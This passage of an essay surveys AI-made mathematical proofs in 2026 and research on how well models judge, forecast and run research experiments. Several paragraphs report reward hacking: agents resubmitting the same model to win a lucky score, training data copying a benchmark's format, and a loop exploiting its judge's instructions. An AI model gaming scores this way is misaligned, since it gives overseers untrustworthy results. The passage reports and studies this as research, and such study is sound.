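The first of the famous 2026 results came in May, when an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. The conjecture is about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives almost 2n. Erdős knew that cleverly scaled grids do slightly better, and he conjectured that no arrangement gives more than n^(1+o(1)) pairs, where the exponent approaches 1 as n grows. The model found arrangements whose exponent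 stays above 1 by a fixed amount.

Its construction comes from algebraic number theory, which studies number systems that extend the whole numbers. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* quotes Gowers as saying that the model "made use of some highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", but he didn't think any human should get credit for the solution itself. The model used existing tools in a new way, as a lot of good human mathematics does. A model trained on the literature of both fields may find a link between them more easily than a specialist in one.

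In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture concerns maps given by polynomials, such as the one that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y). This map's Jacobian determinant, which measures how much it stretches areas near each point, is 1 everywhere, and another polynomial map, (x − y², y), undoes it. The conjecture is that every polynomial map whose Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant has a polynomial inverse. One map with such a determinant that sends two different points to the same place is enough to refute it.

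A computer can check both properties by routine algebra, so this problem suits verified search about as well as a research problem can. Fortune (2026) reports that Alpöge credits Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago with suggesting the problem. Mathew said one can check the answer, but it would be nice to have a story to go with it.

### Six hundred and fifty ideas that failed

A failed attempt at the Riemann hypothesis gives a much better view of the search. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for large enough s is the sum

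ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend this function to the other complex numbers, where it equals zero at infinitely many points. Some of these zeros are the negative even numbers, and the rest determine how evenly the primes are spread. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that the remaining zeros all have real part 1/2, which would put them on a single line.

In August 2026, a member of Anthropic's staff asked an unreleased research version of Claude to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on a particular line. Claude didn't find a proof, but it raised the share of these zeros proved to lie on the line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. Even 100% wouldn't prove the hypothesis, because a few exceptions among infinitely many zeros don't change the percentage.

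The human contribution was small. TechSpot reports that it consisted largely of encouragement, such as telling the model to "keep going". James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, said the problem had needed a "new real idea" and the result seemed to provide one.

Before it found this idea, Claude proposed 650 others in a first round of work, and all of them failed. In the second round it coordinated about 60 subagents, which ran 2,400 commands, wrote hundreds of short programs and downloaded 54 papers. The two rounds used 31 million output tokens. The vast majority went into looking for a route to the proof, and only a small part into writing the paper, which is about 35 pages long.

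Heavy trial and error can therefore lead a system to an idea that an expert considers new. An idea found after 650 failures doesn't count as insight in the sense used here, but the failures used few resources. Even if the first round had used all 31 million tokens, each failed idea would have taken fewer than 48,000, about a fifth of what Nvidia's models used on a typical attempt at an Olympiad-style problem. Claude also had to recognise that those 650 ideas had failed. Its programs could presumably test some of them numerically, which would make a failed idea in number theory much easier to discard than one that needs a long experiment.

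### The Navier–Stokes problem and 130 billion tokens

OpenAI used far more computation on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth or can break down is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that such a flow can break down, with speeds or other quantities growing without limit in a finite time.

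Willison (2026) quotes the company's figures in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. The company set its agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others on 1 September, and they had a proof about 88 hours later. On Navier–Stokes alone, the agents sent each other 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. TechSpot reports that the company used 10,000 agents.

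Nvidia's system used 2.31 billion tokens on the whole 2026 Olympiad, and the Navier–Stokes proof alone took about 56 times as many. Across all the problems, the agents wrote about 300 billion tokens. Willison estimates that these would cost $15 million at the public price of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the tokens for the Navier–Stokes proof would cost $6.5 million. OpenAI used an internal model, however, and its costs are unknown.

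The difference between the totals shows that about 170 billion tokens, more than half, went to problems other than Navier–Stokes, including some that the agents failed to solve. Records of such work are rare. One of these problems was the Riemann hypothesis, which was not proved until November.

The agents found their proof first, and GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to formalize and verify it in Lean. If the agents had no other formal checks along the way, they had to judge for themselves which partial arguments to build on, and they judged well enough to finish the proof. This is harder than AlphaProof's task, where Lean checks every step.

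A late translation into Lean can also hide flaws in the original argument. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that OpenAI's Lean proof doesn't correspond to its written one. The Lean proof still establishes the theorem, but we can't tell from it whether the agents' original argument was sound or the translation repaired it.

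People also influenced the choice of problem. OpenAI started after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. Such a rumour is valuable even without details, because it suggests that current methods could find a proof. Past success rates served the same purpose in Bae's experiments.

The rumour concerned Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematics professor at New York University. They had worked on the problem for almost a year with help from Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and had made their breakthrough on 15 August. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI's model had trained on their Codex sessions. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the work, and that the proofs differ significantly. It said de-identified data from their use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but it couldn't rule this out. An unpublished idea can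 therefore reach a model, which slightly weakens the usual argument that a model can't recall the solution to an open problem.

### How Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, released on 20 November, depended much more on a person. *Transformation* says it seems to have needed its human guide's expertise, unlike other recent AI results. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reproduces much of Alpöge's announcement and dates the work from 6 October to 16 November. The work began with a result about "Stepanov determinants" that OpenAI published on 6 October, so part of the inspiration came from another company's AI.

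Stepanov's method is a way of proving a version of the Riemann hypothesis for equations over finite number systems. To limit the number of solutions, N, it builds a polynomial that is zero at every one of them. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, so N is at most d. The method becomes powerful when the polynomial is zero several times over at each solution, as (x − 1)³ is three times over at x = 1. If this multiplicity is m, then mN is at most d, so

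N ≤ d/m

With a degree of 1,000 and a multiplicity of 10, for example, the limit falls from 1,000 solutions to 100.

It is hard to find anything among the ordinary whole numbers that behaves like multiplicity. Alpöge had two ideas from a simpler setting, one of them new, and steered the work towards a situation where they might combine. There, he and Claude imitated multiplicity with a chain of operations called theta lifts. For a weighted count of the primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X links, which is 1,000 links when X is a million. Alpöge says that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" and singles out this suggestion as the one that should astonish other mathematicians.

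This account comes from the person best placed to judge, and it describes something that looks like insight. But that person is also an enthusiastic Anthropic employee who picked out the suggestions that worked. The announcement doesn't give the number of agents, tokens or chains that Claude tried and abandoned. It does show that a specialist with years of preparation narrowed the search before Claude made its best proposals. In the earlier formulas, Alpöge's guidance raised p, but we don't know by how much because nobody has published a comparable run without it.

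Readers can trust the theorem without relying on the account of how the proof was found. Alpöge released the proof only in Lean, as about 17 million lines of code, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) confirmed that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles and proves exactly that statement, and that several independently written checkers accept the proof. In a separate check, Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

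A shortened version with about 76,000 lines appeared on 25 November, so more than 99% of the original code was unnecessary. AlphaProof's contest proofs also contained unnecessary code, though far less of it. The length of a machine-written proof is therefore a poor guide to how much mathematics it contains.

### Whether the proof contains a new idea

Mathematicians haven't yet decided how much of the Riemann proof is new. In March, Terence Tao had said that people prize the problem partly because they expect a proof to need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks the proof is too long, too broad and too rough for anyone to say whether it contains either.

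On first impressions, the proof seems to combine an enormous amount of existing theory. According to Torres's digest, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio says the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Tao, on a first look, found much of the Langlands program, a web of links between number theory and other fields, and a lot of arithmetic geometry. But a proof that uses known theory in nearly every line can still depend on one new idea for choosing which theory to use, and the chain of √X theta lifts may be such an idea.

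Experts are having trouble finding out. One told Quanta Magazine that Alpöge's outline reads as if an insane person had written it, and that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously. Rubinstein has been writing a guide in ordinary mathematical language with the help of three AI systems. By 22 November it was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen hypotheses stated without full proof.

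Very few people know all the theory the proof uses, so a step that would be a leap for almost any human may be fairly natural for a model that has read all of it. Such a step would be weaker evidence that the model could show foresight in a field where the useful facts haven't been written down yet.

### Why the announcements can't give a success rate

One verified proof shows that an AI system, or a person working with one, can make such a discovery, but not how often the same system fails. In August, OpenAI announced results from its Astra model on ten open problems, with Lean certificates for all ten. At the highest success rate that the October figures allow, Astra would have had to try about 110 problems to solve ten, though someone who read only the announcement would see a perfect record.

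Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, who points out that people could reasonably suspect that the famous problems AI has solved just happened to be easy for it. The Riemann hypothesis is less open to this objection than most results because it was the problem people had most often named in advance, so nobody chose it after seeing what AI could solve.

That protects against choosing the problem afterwards, but not against choosing which attempt to report. Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis in August, and OpenAI's agents had failed in September. Both failures became public because the same efforts had also produced the better bound on the zeros and the Navier–Stokes proof. Other attempts may have produced nothing and gone unannounced.

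The published figures for time and tokens have the same selection bias. The three hours per result in October, the 31 million tokens in August and the 130 billion in September all come from successful work. No figure has been published for the Riemann proof. The Navier–Stokes proof used about 4,200 times as many tokens as the result on the zeros, so no single case shows how much computation a discovery typically takes.

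First Proof avoids most of these difficulties because its organisers choose the questions before any system sees them and then report every outcome. The same approach could work for unsolved problems if a company published its list of targets before starting and then reported every outcome.

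## Tests outside mathematics, including machine learning research

Most research has no equivalent of Lean, but skill gained in mathematics would still be useful there if it carried over. Researchers have tested whether it does by training models on mathematics alone and then giving them other work.

### What training on mathematics improves elsewhere

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, examined more than 20 openly available reasoning models. Most of those that did well in mathematics hadn't improved much elsewhere. Because the models differed in many ways, Huan and colleagues also trained two versions of one 14-billion-parameter model, using only mathematics problems. One version imitated correct solutions from a larger model, and the other learned by RL, with a reward for each correct final answer.

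| Test | Before training | After imitation | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, average of four benchmarks | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
| GPQA (science) | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6% | 34.8% | 40.2% |
| Conversation, instructions and similar tasks, average of four benchmarks | 45.7% | 21.1% | 53.2% |

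RL on mathematics raised every score in the table, while imitation lowered half of them. Of the four benchmarks from GPQA to HeadQA, the planning benchmark accounts for about two-thirds of RL's total gain. Both RL and imitation raised the planning score from 11% to more than 65%, so part of that gain may come from learning to give answers in the expected form. On the other three benchmarks, RL added an average of 9.5 percentage points, compared with 26 in mathematics.

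The RL version also stayed closer to the original model. RL mostly changed the model's use of words such as "But" and "So", which connect the steps of an argument, whereas imitation also changed its use of many words unrelated to the task. RL may therefore have strengthened general habits of reasoning, which help whenever an answer follows from known facts.

Theoretical physics, like mathematics, has many problems whose answers follow from the question. Tabarrok (2026), in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, quotes the summary of TheoPhysEval, a set of 50 unpublished research-level problems that would typically take a world expert up to about a day each. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 98% of them correctly, at an average cost of less than $3. It could search the literature and run calculations, but it received no hints. The result shows that strong performance extends to this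 field too, though not how much of the agent's ability came from training on mathematics.

### Written criteria in place of a checker

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers, and most fields have no answer key. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes scoring answers with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. A language model writes the rubric from the question and a reference answer, and labels each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall (a common mistake or omission).

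Suppose a question asks why a model's test score suddenly rose, and the cause is that test questions leaked into the training data. A rubric might give 5 points for naming the leak, 3 for explaining how to confirm it, and 1 for brevity. If the reward is the share of points earned, a long answer that names only the leak, without explaining how to confirm it, gets 5/9. A long answer that lists ten possible causes, including the leak, also gets 5/9. RL will encourage both answers unless a pitfall criterion penalises unsupported guesses.

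*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, reports that combining rubrics for open-ended questions with automatic checks for closed-form problems worked better than either alone. Some rubrics for mathematics penalise spurious reasoning that a check of the final answer would miss. In mathematics, the rubric supplements a reliable checker, but in fields without one, the model learns from whatever the rubric wrongly accepts.

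Models can find such weaknesses even without training on the rubric. Huang and Yang's Olympiad loop, for example, exploited a loophole in its judge's instructions. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, which describes three research projects at Arcadia Impact, reports that models told to raise a score sometimes cheat brazenly, and that it seems hard to predict when. The scores also often failed to measure what the task was meant to achieve, so even an honest improvement could be of little use.

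Rubrics have a further limit in research. Someone can write criteria for a well-designed experiment, but no reference answer exists for the result of an experiment that nobody has run.

### Predicting which idea will work

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can predict which of two ideas, such as two methods for getting a chatbot to break its safety rules, did better on most of a set of benchmarks. Both ideas in a pair come from the same published paper, so the experiments are comparable. The test has 1,585 pairs, and at least one idea in each pair appeared after the training cutoff of the main model, GPT-4.1.

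Without special training, GPT-4.1 was right about 51% of the time. Wen, Si and colleagues then trained it on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs and added a program that finds and summarises older papers. This system was right 77% of the time. The same training raised an older model, GPT-3.5-turbo, only from 45% to 54%, so accuracy also depended on what the model already knew.

The gain from training may be smaller than it looks. Each model judged every pair twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and an inconsistent answer counted as wrong. A model that guessed at random both times would therefore score 25%, not 50%. If GPT-4.1 had been inconsistent on 30% of the pairs, for example, a score of 51% would mean it was right on 73% of the rest.

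Wen, Si and colleagues also recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing. Each of 45 pairs went to five of them, who took about nine minutes per judgment. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs, no better than chance, while the system was right on 29. Counting only the best researcher on each topic, chosen after the results were in, would have raised the researchers' total only to 27.

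These researchers showed little of the foresight that Aschenbrenner attributes to senior staff. But they were judging experiments they hadn't worked on, and both ideas in each comparison had been good enough to appear in a paper. A senior researcher who rejects an intern's suggestion knows the project and may be rejecting a much weaker idea.

Unpublished ideas are closer to what a laboratory has to judge. The system was right in 21 of 33 comparisons between an unpublished idea and a standard method. Random guessing would do at least as well about 8% of the time, so the evidence is suggestive but weak. All the ideas were about prompting language models, and researchers had spent an average of 103 hours implementing each one.

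Even modest accuracy could save a lot of computing. Choosing between two ideas isn't the same as accepting or rejecting one, but suppose a forecaster accepts 77% of good ideas and 23% of bad ones. If one idea in 1,000 is good, a laboratory that tests only accepted ideas needs about 300 full training runs per success, compared with 1,000 if it tests every idea. With rates of 64% and 36%, it needs about 560.

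Later work suggests that such forecasts don't require much computing. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), small specially trained models matched or beat frontier models, though the paper doesn't measure how much they would help in choosing new ideas. In *MLE-World* (2026), a model trained to predict the results of machine learning programs beat two larger general-purpose models and simple methods such as copying the result of the most similar earlier program. In all these cases, the ability to predict came from records of earlier experiments.

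### Reaching an expert's result with less computing

Research also involves learning from each result and deciding what to try next. Jaffe and Sherburn tested how well AI models do this on eight tasks, such as choosing the data for a language model's initial training. The model being tested proposes experiments, and a second model, which is the same in every test, writes the code and runs the experiments. Each attempt can use one Nvidia H100 chip for up to 40 hours. At least two human experts tried each task under the same limits, and the model's result is compared with the best human attempt.

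The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had a compute multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it would need about 17 hours of computing to match a score the expert reached with 40 hours. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. The multiplier of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, although their final scores have doubled only every 14.6 months.

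This is the most direct evidence so far that better judgement can replace experiments. Differences in programming skill can't explain the result, since every model and expert relied on the same programmer.

The tasks were unusually favourable, however. Scoring usually took less than ten minutes and had little noise. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop wasn't statistically significant with so few tasks, and the experts used as the baseline had been able to see their scores. But a drop of this size would matter if it were real, because frontier researchers often have to invent their own measure of progress.

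The models also succeeded without new ideas. A language model acting as judge reviewed 540 of their final submissions and found none with a component that was missing from the literature. Most of the stronger submissions combined known methods. The experts' submissions contained no new components either, so 40 hours on one chip may be too little to develop one, or the tasks may not require one.

Thinking longer between experiments may help. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep working until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It often wrote down numerical predictions before seeing the results, and listed reasons to stop an experiment early. Its multiplier was 1.38 times as high as before, but the 95% interval, from 0.86 to 2.18, includes 1, which would mean no improvement.

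### Judging proposals that nobody has tested

Some research is hard to score even after it is finished, so *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) uses experts' opinions to test how well models judge proposals for AI safety research. A language model wrote the proposals. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, first alone and then after a discussion with a colleague. In each of the benchmark's 92 pairs, the same researcher scored the two proposals at least two points apart and was strongly confident in both scores. A model has to pick the proposal that this researcher preferred.

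The best of 19 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the choices. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would match 77%. If 19 models guessed at random on all 92 choices, the best would be expected to match about 60%, so Fable 5's score alone is little evidence of skill. However, its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, which is harder to explain by luck. The other 18 models scored within the range expected from guessing.

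Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing that question improved their accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

A low score on TASTE shows that a model disagrees with experts, who may themselves be wrong. Before discussion, and without selecting for confidence, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. Suppose two researchers each pick the better proposal with probability r, and their mistakes are independent. They agree with probability

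r² + (1 − r)²

The 77% agreement on the final benchmark gives an r of about 87%. A perfect judge would match 87% of the labels, and a model that matches 60% would pick the better proposal about 64% of the time. On this assumption, errors in the labels explain only a small part of the models' poor results. But if the researchers share a mistaken belief, as Nvidia's model judges did on two Olympiad problems, the labels could be much less accurate than the researchers' agreement suggests.

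The researchers' discussions show what they disagreed about. In 23% of cases, they had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. In 21%, they weighed importance, novelty or the chance of success differently. Experiments could settle the factual disagreements, but not how much novelty is worth.

A reader of the forum version of *TASTE* objected that the researchers seem to have had only about ten minutes per proposal, while Fable 5 used few tokens and couldn't search the web. Both might do better with more time. *TastyBench* uses how fast a paper gains citations instead of expert ratings. This measures influence, but influential papers aren't always right, and a proposal has no citations yet.

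### When a trial takes half an hour

AI systems do much better at safety research when they can test their ideas quickly. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents ten measurable faults to reduce in small open models. One was sycophancy, or agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tested them and shared the results.

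Training with each method took about 30 minutes on one GPU. The agents tested 1,601 methods, which took about 800 GPU-hours of training, or about 80 for each fault. Their best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score.

Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers contributed 30 ideas on seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. In that time, five agents could have trained at most about 64 methods if each method took the full half hour.

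The researchers, however, submitted their ideas without seeing any results or getting a second try. Chen, Wen and Kirchner therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. They also point out that taking the best of about 150 noisy scores makes the agents look better than they are. If all 150 methods were equally good, the highest score would still be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. Luck can't explain the whole result, because for each fault, the leading method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

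Claude Opus 4.8, the model behind these agents, did no better than chance on TASTE. The two tests measure different things, but the theory of verified search predicts this contrast when each trial takes little computing. Starting the agents from human ideas made no clear difference, perhaps because so many trials soon make up for a poor start. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes an earlier project that also had a score to aim for, in which nine agents spent 800 hours and about $18,000 to close 97% of a performance gap.

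The agents' methods were mostly variations on familiar ones. For sycophancy, 98% used the same basic approach from an earlier paper. When Chen, Wen and Kirchner accepted only methods that a model judge rated as novel, the agents did at least as well on the benchmarks they were optimising. In separate behavioural tests, the novel method was much better for one fault and worse for another.

Repeated testing also sometimes rewarded cheating, which a monitor found in 39 of the 1,601 cases. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a better score by chance. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Another 10 involved training data that copied the format of a benchmark. Resubmitting was the only form of cheating that ever worked, and only one resubmission reached the top three for its fault.

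Trials on larger models take more computing, so agents can run fewer of them. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude Sonnet 5 design training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested just over 50 solutions. The best closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for Anthropic's own full training. About 50 trials were enough here, but the same kind of automated audit guided the search and measured its success.

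Chen, Wen and Kirchner expect progress to slow when a fault appears only after an agent has worked for days, since each test then needs many long runs. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues for a more serious concern, that in research people can't easily check, automated researchers could produce convincing but badly wrong evidence that an AI system is safe, even if they aren't trying to deceive anyone. More trials wouldn't help, because the mistake is in the judgement of the results.

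### Forecasting events

Forecasters can't use trial and error on the event they are predicting, because it happens only once. ForecastBench compares the forecasts of AI systems with those of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In July, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best AI systems had probably become about as accurate as superforecasters.

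AI systems can therefore make good judgments about questions whose answers don't exist yet. But they often have help that a machine learning researcher judging a new training method usually lacks. On some ForecastBench questions, forecasters see the current price in a prediction market, which already combines many people's opinions. According to *The copier line*, 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse than the price they were shown, and none demonstrably beat it. Forecasters can also often use a long series of past results, such as the number of cars Tesla delivered in each earlier quarter.

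### Why a proof differs from an experiment

A theorem's premises determine whether it is true. For example, a short proof shows that the sum of the first n odd numbers is n² for every n, so nobody needs to add up the first million to check. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but it doesn't require any new facts about the outside world.

A training run is also a calculation. In principle, the code, the data and the random starting values determine the result. But a description of an idea leaves out most of these details, and for large models nobody knows a general way to find the result without doing the run.

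A very simple case shows what is missing. Suppose a model has one adjustable number, w, and its error is ½aw², where a measures how steeply the error curves. Training repeatedly replaces w with

(1 − ηa)w

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. The best value of w is zero, and training approaches it only if η is between 0 and 2/a. If a is 4, a learning rate of 0.4 multiplies w by −0.6 at each step, so the error shrinks. A learning rate of 0.6 multiplies it by −1.4, so the error grows without limit.

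Anyone who knows *a* can predict the result on paper. But a large model has billions of adjustable numbers, and the curvature differs between directions, depends on the data and changes during training. No paper or textbook lists these values for a model nobody has trained. Better reasoning can help researchers identify which facts matter, but they still have to measure them.

Part of an experiment's result is also random. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, given the results of earlier ones. Repeating the last score gave an average error of 0.61, in units of the typical change from one experiment to the next. To measure the randomness, they repeated 24 experiments nine times each with new random seeds. Even a forecaster who knew the true average result of every experiment would have had an error of at least 0.21. So about a third of the simple method's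 error was unpredictable, and models have eliminated about half of the rest.

The experts handled this randomness better than the models did. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1, a newer version of the model that led on TASTE, rarely repeated an experiment. Repeating an experiment a few times can prevent many more runs from being wasted on following up a lucky result.

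### What small experiments and theory can save

Reasoning alone can't supply every fact, but researchers can often get the missing ones from small experiments. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) describes several ways to do this. Scaling laws predict a large model's performance from a series of smaller models. Other methods predict a training run's final result from its early results, so researchers can stop unpromising runs before they finish.

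Suppose a model's error is 3.0 after training with 1 unit of compute, 2.5 with 10 units and 2.25 with 100. The second tenfold increase reduced the error by 0.25, half as much as the first. If this pattern continues, training with 1,000 units should reduce it by another 0.125, to about 2.125. The three small runs use 111 units in total, while the large run they predict would use 1,000. A laboratory choosing between two designs could use 222 units on small runs instead of 2,000 on large ones.

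Theory can also reduce the number of runs. In the one-number example, a single measurement of *a* rules out every learning rate above 2/*a*. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* cites work by Jansen and colleagues in which theories drawn from the literature predicted later results better than a model's stored knowledge did. Researchers can combine these methods by using a forecaster to choose which ideas to test in small runs, then using those results to choose which to test in large ones.

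Some of the agents' results support this approach. The methods that Chen, Wen and Kirchner's agents found on small models also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, though frontier models are much larger than that. If Josephson is right about the largest gains, small experiments will save the most computing on modest improvements, and the most valuable ideas will still depend on foresight or on trials that use a lot of computing.
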